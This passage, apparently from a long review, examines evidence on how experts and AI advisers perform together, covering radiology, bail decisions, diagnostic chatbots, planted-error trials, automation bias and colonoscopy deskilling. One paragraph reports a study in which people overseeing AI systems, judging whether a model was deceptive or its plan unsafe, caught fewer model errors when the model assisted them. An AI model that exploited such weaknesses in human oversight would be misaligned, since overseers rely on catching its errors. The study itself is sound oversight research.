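| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
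| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

Clinicians and the machine together did better than either alone on three tasks, and on all three the clinicians alone were slightly better than the machine. On every task where the machine alone was better than the clinicians, the pair did worse than the machine, though on the small-bowel task the difference was only 21 of 4,480 readings.

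Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts show that the knee radiologists mostly ignored the machine. When a radiologist was wrong and the machine right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 readings. When the radiologist was right and the machine wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223. On the other three tasks where the pair fell short, clinicians kept between 59% and 66% of the wrong answers that the machine could have corrected. The colitis doctors were just as reluctant to change their answers, but fewer of their answers were wrong to begin with.

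The numbers are less reliable than they look. The spinal study used only 12 X-rays and the heartbeat study only 20 ECGs, though many clinicians read each one. In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the machine. The two that used a real machine, on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, had the two best ratios.

### More than a hundred experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split in 2024, when they pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives their results as Hedges' *g*, where 0.5 is a medium effect.

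| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 |

The last row covers the case in dispute, where the machine was better than the person. Giving the person the final say made performance about half a standard deviation worse than the machine's alone, although people still did 0.74 standard deviations better with the advice than without it.

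Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment in which people from the same pool used the same interface on different tasks. The machine was right 73% of the time on both tasks below, so in each an override had to overcome odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the machine's favor.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
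| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people alone did little better than chance, and they lowered the machine's accuracy by four percentage points. On birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the machine made in every 100 images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine with it. That may be so, but people who know birds can also supply the right answer more often when the machine is wrong.

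In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person saw the machine's output and then decided. The results therefore apply to advisory use and provide little evidence about dividing the work between person and machine, which only three experiments tried. About 85% of the measurements came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where the pair did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks such as writing text or making images, the pair did 0.19 better, which could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a clear difference to how well the pair did.

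Many participants were students or people recruited online, so the averages may not hold for specialists. The results also varied greatly between experiments. The comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because the baseline is the higher of two measured scores, and when those scores are close, chance is likely to have inflated the higher one.

Most of the experiments predate chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI only. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Across 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. The AI had also worked alone in only 171 of those measurements, and in these the pair scored 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments of the 54 in this comparison reduces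 the shortfall to 0.20.

In the new analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues report that AI improved people's performance by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were stronger. This fits the 2024 results, but they report it only for the comparison with people alone. It therefore does not show whether a person improves on a stronger chatbot, and the −0.54 still rests on older systems. They also found better results on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations, which had made no difference in 2024, were associated with larger gains over people alone. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because experiments that divided the work or offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

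In over 90% of the new measurements, nobody tested how well the AI performed alone. The hospital in the first section also left out this test, comparing its radiologist only with her own earlier performance.

### Two mistakes with a good adviser

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigates the errors in reasoning that experts make when they use an AI's advice. Co-author Pranav Rajpurkar wants separate roles for radiologists and AI. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI's estimates added, and with both added. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and was not given the histories. Five specialists in chest radiology, who did have the histories, supplied the reference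 answers.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference answers. This modest gain supports the claim that experts can use facts the machine lacks. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when its estimate was near the middle of the range.

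More information can never hurt someone who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have been weighing it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how readers combined the two sources. In odds form, it says that

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (reader's own odds)^0.88

where the strength is how many times likelier the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Both exponents would be 1 for a reader who gave each source its full weight. Take an undecided radiologist, with odds of 1 to 1, who receives evidence of strength 9. At full weight it would take her from 50% to 90%. With an exponent of 0.26, she stops at 64%.

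The second mistake is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own. Suppose one patient in ten has fluid in the lungs. A radiologist sees a shadow on an image and puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate from the same image is 30%. Since that is well above the usual 10%, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's 30% mostly reflects the shadow she has already counted, and such a low estimate from the same shadow should probably have lowered hers. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's evidence as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

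These two mistakes make simple advice to radiologists risky, because telling them to trust the AI more would correct the first but make the second worse.

Perfectly combining the radiologist's and the AI's assessments would have given an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so working together could have helped. But given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy Agarwal and colleagues found seldom used AI-assisted readers. A radiologist's reading cost about $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the policy gave almost every case to the AI. If a miss cost enough, it brought in a radiologist for about half of the cases, mostly without showing them the AI's estimate.

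This is good evidence for dividing cases, with some reservations. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, without marking anything on the image. The reference answers were also expert opinion, so "accurate" here means close to what five specialists thought. And despite the average result, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided skill reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who knew their own accuracy tended to gain more.

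### Why confidence cannot settle a disagreement

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule, such as following whichever is more confident, can safely replace the radiologist in deciding whether to trust the human or the machine. This holds even if both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, their 80% estimates come true 80% of the time.

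A small invented example shows the problem. A doctor and a machine each estimate the chance of illness for 15 patients:

| Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 3 | 2 |

Following whichever of a doctor and a machine is more confident can be less accurate than following either alone, even when both are calibrated. In an example with 15 patients, the doctor gives ten an 80% chance of being ill, and eight of them are. The doctor gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them are ill. The machine gives the same numbers of 80% and 40% estimates, with the same results, but it disagrees with the doctor on four patients, all of them healthy. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each is right for 11 of the 15. Because 80% is further from 50% than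 40% is, following the more confident one means calling all four disputed patients ill, which leaves only nine patients correctly classified. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for the disputed patients, so it leads to the same errors.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns such estimates into a yes or a no. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, there is some set of cases on which it does worse than the weaker of the two. The only exception is when one party is certain. If a calibrated doctor is 100% sure, no information the machine has can make her wrong, so a hospital can safely let the machine decide and have her override it only when she is that sure. Being 95% sure is not enough, because her 95% is an average over all the cases where she feels that way, and the ones where the machine disagrees may be the ones she gets wrong. This is close to Meehl's advice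 to reserve overrides for broken legs.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the problem. One is independence, which comes up again in the discussion of pooling. The other is a record of how the expert and the machine have done together. Anyone with enough past cases like those in the table would learn that the patient is healthy when the two disagree, and usually ill when both estimate 40%. A rule that used both facts would get 14 of the 15 cases right. The rules for deferring cases in an earlier section are learned from records of this kind.

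The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not prove that collaboration usually fails. It also assumes that the rule uses only the two estimates, while a doctor can also look at the patient. But real machines are often worse than the theorem assumes. Xu and colleagues' model, for example, was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

### How much of the evidence is new

The harm from double counting depends on how much of the machine's evidence the expert already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. On its own, a flag from either means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If they work from separate evidence, a second flag raises the chance to 83%. If both reacted to the same spot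 on the same scan, the second flag leaves it at 6.5%. A doctor who cannot tell whether the evidence is separate may operate on a healthy patient.

Their model describes an expert who always assumes the evidence is separate. It measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let *λ* be the share of the machine's evidence that the expert already has. Showing her the machine's answer improves her estimate only if the machine's precision exceeds

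(*p* + *h*) × (2*λ* − 1)

where *h* is the precision of her own evidence and *p* that of what everyone knew beforehand. When *λ* is below one half, this is negative, so even a poor machine helps. The other threshold, above which the machine does better without her, has a longer formula. With *p* and *h* both set to 1, so that a machine with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the expert, the two thresholds give these results:

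| Share of the machine's evidence the expert already has | Expert alone is best | Expert with the machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Every row ends with the machine alone, and Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if machines keep improving and people's use of them does not. That conclusion depends largely on the second condition, because an expert who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something, however good the machine became, as long as she had any evidence of her own. This is difficult in practice because researchers have yet to measure the overlap for real doctors and machines. It is presumably high for a radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray, and lower for a GP who has examined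 the patient when the AI has only a questionnaire.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

People in experiments know that no patient or defendant will suffer for their mistakes. Bail hearings offer evidence from real decisions, because judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide whether to release someone awaiting trial.

The results are hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can partly solve it where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendant whom strict judges detain, and researchers can use the behaviour of those released defendants to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved.

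Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used such comparisons in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), with data from New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in the order a model ranked them could have cut crime before trial by up to about a quarter without detaining more people, or cut the number detained by around 40% without increasing crime. Because the judges in the data did not have the model, these estimates help show whether it outperforms judges, but not whether a judge who had its advice would improve on it.

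In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations and could overrule them. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

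A court that looked only at the average would abolish overrides and lose the contribution of its best judges. It could instead record each judge's overrides and give more discretion to those who use it well, but it would first have to agree on what counts as using it well. In the studies, a judge's score depends mainly on whether released defendants commit offences or miss court, but a judge may knowingly accept the risk of releasing a defendant whose children have nobody else to look after them.

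### A chatbot that argues back

Two trials that used the same written cases suggest that how a machine presents its advice matters a great deal. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 physicians ordinary access to GPT-4 and let another 25 use only their usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

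In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited discussion. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

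| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

In the earlier trial, doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that scored 92% on its own. In the later trial, they closed most of the gap between their scores and the model's. The model's own performance can't explain the improvement, because it was about the same in both trials (its median in the later one was 89.5%).

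Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain, but some of it might have come from simply showing every doctor a good answer, without any synthesis or criticism. In the first trial, the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave the AI when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own, so the doctors may have received much worse answers than the ones that scored 92%. In the second trial, the instructions were built in.

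The later trial is the strongest evidence here that doctors can use a good AI as an adviser without wasting its abilities, but it does not show that they improved on it. The AI still scored highest, though the difference between its score and the doctors' was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect differences of ten points, so it could easily have missed a two-point loss or gain. The doctors who answered first clearly improved on their own initial answers after using the AI. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by 102 points in all, and fell in 12, by 13 points.

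The design also failed to keep the two opinions separate. When the doctor went first, the AI saw the doctor's answers before giving its own supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. What looked like confirmation was therefore partly the doctor's own opinion repeated.

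### Pooling answers instead of reviewing them

Pooling avoids that problem. The expert and the machine each respond without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed formula combines the two. The expert therefore cannot give up her own correct answer for the machine's wrong one, or reject the machine's correct answer because she dislikes it.

For two lists of diagnoses, the formula can simply give three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and heart failure, while the machine lists lung cancer, a blood clot in the lung and asthma. The clot wins with four points, although neither put it first. A doctor with the final say would more likely have chosen between pneumonia and lung cancer. Agreement is also more informative here than on a yes-or-no question, because two independent guessers seldom pick the same wrong disease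 out of hundreds.

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and their partners combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had given for written cases with independent answers from language models. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of the physicians or the models alone, mainly because people and models tended to make different mistakes, so a right answer from one could often outweigh a wrong answer from the other.

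Pooling is not exempt from the odds that an override has to beat. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a doctor 80%, with independent errors. Where they disagree, the machine is right more than twice as often as she is, so the best formula always follows the machine and her answer never changes anything. Three such doctors can change something. The best formula then follows the machine unless all three disagree with it:

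| Who can overrule the machine | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Ratio *c*/*w* | Right in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | | 900 |
| One doctor, whenever she disagrees | 80 | 180 | 4 | 800 |
| Three doctors, only if unanimous | 51 | 7 | 64 | 944 |

The three doctors are individually no better than the one. Their ratio exceeds 9 because three people working independently seldom make the same mistake, whereas all of one doctor's mistakes take effect when she has the final say. If the three trained together and tend to misread the same images, the ratio will be well below 64, and a hospital would have to measure it on past cases before giving them a veto.

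Pooling answers by formula can use what a doctor knows about a patient only if it shows in her answer. The formula will override that answer as readily when it rests on a decisive fact the machine lacks as when it rests on a hunch. Pooling also needs every expert to answer every case. Requiring three readers per scan would make little sense for a screening programme that bought the machine because it could no longer find two.

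## Can experts catch the machine's errors, and keep the skill to do so?

Pooling needs several experts for every case, so most hospitals will probably keep asking one person to check the machine's answer. That protects patients only if she notices the machine's errors and keeps the skill to do so after years of relying on it. To study whether experts notice errors, researchers have mainly planted mistakes in a machine's advice. Much of the evidence on whether the skill lasts comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

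### Why errors are hard to catch

Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that gets worse during the day, and her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is usually fatal, and cited as evidence an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. The physicians in the experiment had received no electromyogram results. Because the wrong answer was as fluent as a right one and also cited evidence, they could find the mistake only by checking the answer against the case.

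Going back to the case takes time. A physician who works out the diagnosis herself in order to check the machine spends about as long as she would without it, and if she spends less, she is taking part of the answer on trust. The time also buys less as the machine improves. Suppose each check takes five minutes and finds 80% of the errors:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors found | Checking time per error found |
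|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.8 | 104 hours |

The last row is optimistic, because few people would still check carefully after two and a half working weeks without finding anything.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the phrase "irony of automation" for this kind of problem, in which a system meant to reduce people's work gives them the new and tiring job of watching it. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, looked for signs of it in 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. Programs that write up consultations reduced effort and roughly halved the odds of burnout, though only among people who volunteered to use them early. Programs that read images or support decisions had mixed effects and sometimes increased the workload. In one evaluation,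 software for prostate scans improved radiologists' diagnoses but did not reduce their workload. Gong and colleagues rate the evidence on these programs as very uncertain, and no study separately measured the burden of checking.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a doctor to act on bad advice or miss something the machine did not flag. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an example from ordinary practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The error led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

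Doctors who accept bad advice often accept good advice too. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly increased the chance of a right decision, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. According to the same article, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong answers more often. Non-specialists and junior trainees would also gain most from a reliable adviser.

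Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. The knee radiologists in the previous section did this when they kept most of the wrong answers that the machine could have corrected. This mistake is harder to notice than automation bias, where the record shows the advice that misled the doctor. When a doctor ignores a correct warning, her error looks like any other human mistake.

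### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial that included the woman with drooping eyelids. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

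| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice on the other three ranked the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time. They caught many of the errors but still got more than a third of those cases wrong, even after a course that had taught them to be careful.

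Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations caused automation bias. Their design cannot quite establish this, because no group worked without AI. If physicians would also have got 62% of those cases right without AI, the flawed advice did no harm, and the gap between the groups shows only how much good advice helps.

An earlier American experiment includes the missing comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Their accuracy was 73.0% on the first two cases, which they judged without AI. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model in three cases and from a systematically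 biased one in three others. About half of the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Here the bad advice clearly did harm, since the clinicians would have done better with no AI. A biased prediction lowered their accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. Even so, using the AI for every patient would raise a clinician's average accuracy if fewer than about one prediction in five were biased (2.9 divided by 14.2).

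That calculation needs the rate at which real advice is flawed, which neither experiment measured. Both tested how bad advice affects a clinician's answer, but the researchers made half of the test recommendations flawed on purpose, so that proportion doesn't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use.

Each error may also do a different amount of harm in practice than in an experiment. Clinicians at work may catch fewer errors, because someone who has not seen one for a month has less reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one in every second case. But they can also ask the patient another question or repeat a test. Real errors also tend to fall on cases that people find difficult, whereas researchers can plant one in a case that most physicians would have got right alone. Following a wrong machine does no extra harm if the clinician would have been wrong anyway.

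*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using errors that the models made themselves. It asked 416 people recruited online to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI system was being deceptive or whether its plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone, some chose from three answers suggested by the model Sonnet, and some worked through a version of the task that Gemini had split into parts and mostly filled in. Each result below uses the most common answer among three people.

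| | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

People with Gemini's help were slightly more accurate overall but corrected 40% fewer of its errors. An organisation that tracked only their accuracy would think that oversight had improved. Showing people alternatives did not solve the problem. In one set of questions about deception, Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. Only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the right one, even though the interface did not show which answer Sonnet preferred.

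The participants were not experts, and the study's design does not prove that the help caused the change. But the result matters to anyone who wants people to check a machine's work, because checking is useful only on the items the machine gets wrong.

### Explanations and confidence signals

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explaining how the biased model reached its answers did not clearly help clinicians reject the wrong ones. The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the model, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the explanations should have been easy to reject because they showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

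Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know a model could be systematically biased. Rudin objects that a heat map does not show how a model uses the area it highlights, so the participants may have taken the highlighted bone as a sign that the machine had detected something they had missed.

A warning about the particular case seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the Pakistani experiment with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a green, yellow or red light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.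 The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial does not show which of the two pieces of information helped. I also expect the traffic light to work less well on real errors. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so other models had no reason to make the same mistakes and could probably detect them. Models more often share real errors, and when three models make the same error, the light will be green despite it. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

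A model's confidence scores can also help experts decide which answers to check first. Sonnet's scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which would still leave many errors among the high-confidence answers.

### Answering first and learning the outcome

Another common proposal is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's. They then have their own opinion to compare with the advice, and cannot mistake the machine's reasoning for theirs. The evidence so far is disappointing. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. Bihorac describes another experiment, by Schlicker and colleagues, in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI adviser gradually became less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more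 accurate overall.

Having doctors answer before they see the machine's advice also uses up most of the time the machine was supposed to save. A hospital might therefore ask them to do this only in a sample of cases, to record how the advice changes their answers.

Doctors might do better if they found out afterwards whether they or the machine had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies told participants which answers were correct. The table shows how the person and the machine together compared with the better of the two alone, in Hedges' *g*.

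| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Explanations were associated with synergy only when people also got feedback. This makes sense, because people who learn the outcome can find out which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But the result is tentative. The 0.30 estimate comes from 24 measurements and could be due to chance, and only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have found more synergy for another reason, such as an easier task. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

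Experts also learn less from feedback on a good machine than on a poor one. If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a doctor who learns the outcome of 30 cases has only a 26% chance of seeing an error. She mostly learns to trust the machine, which is correct on average but does not help her recognise the exceptions. She would learn more by studying a mix of the machine's past errors and right answers, which a hospital that audits its system would already have.

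### The Polish colonoscopy study

A doctor also needs to be able to do the task herself so that she can recognise a wrong answer and take over when the machine fails. Colonoscopy is a good procedure for studying the loss of this ability because it has a standard measure of performance. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

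In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the program was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

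| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If the program caused the fall, trials that compare examinations with and without AI would exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the unaided group would be doing worse than they did before they first used it.

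But the third row also gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. Even with the program switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 before the program arrived to 1,382 after.

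After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients, an objection the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou raises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). She adds that the study did not record how long endoscopists spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The overall detection rate was 25.7%, below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to clinics that start with a higher rate. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination did not change.

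Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had become less focused and less motivated when the program was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the endoscopists in Poland still knew what an adenoma looks like but were searching differently, and they might recover quickly.

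In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favourably, as "skill reallocation". They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool fails. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study gives no sign that anything else improved. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and asked for better trials.

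### A later test in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

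| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it and made no clear difference to the others. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. Six endoscopists did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

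The Norwegian study is better evidence than the Polish one because it was planned in advance and had far more examinations per doctor, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured slightly different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with it and days without. Both results could be right if people look less carefully while they are used to having help and return to their old habits once it is gone.

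A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But the study ran for three years, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting any harm is. Loss of skill in colonoscopy is plausible but not yet established.

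### How people learn from a stronger machine

Expert Go players have improved since a machine overtook them. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. After AlphaGo appeared, professionals made better decisions. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

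Some of this improvement may be memorisation, since a player who copies a program's opening moves will score well when another program grades the moves. Still, the players had to choose their moves without help in tournament games, so they had learned something.

Professional Go differs from Polish colonoscopy in two ways that probably matter. Go players use programs to study but compete without them, so they never stop practising unaided. They can also investigate why the machine was right by trying their own move instead and seeing where the game goes wrong. An endoscopist who sees a box on the screen learns that it may contain a growth, but not whether she would have found it herself or what she should have been looking at.

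An experiment with medical students in China, which Bihorac also describes, tested something close to the second difference. Fan and colleagues let some students get answers from an AI. Others used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and a third group had no AI. A week after the tools were withdrawn, all of the students tried one difficult case:

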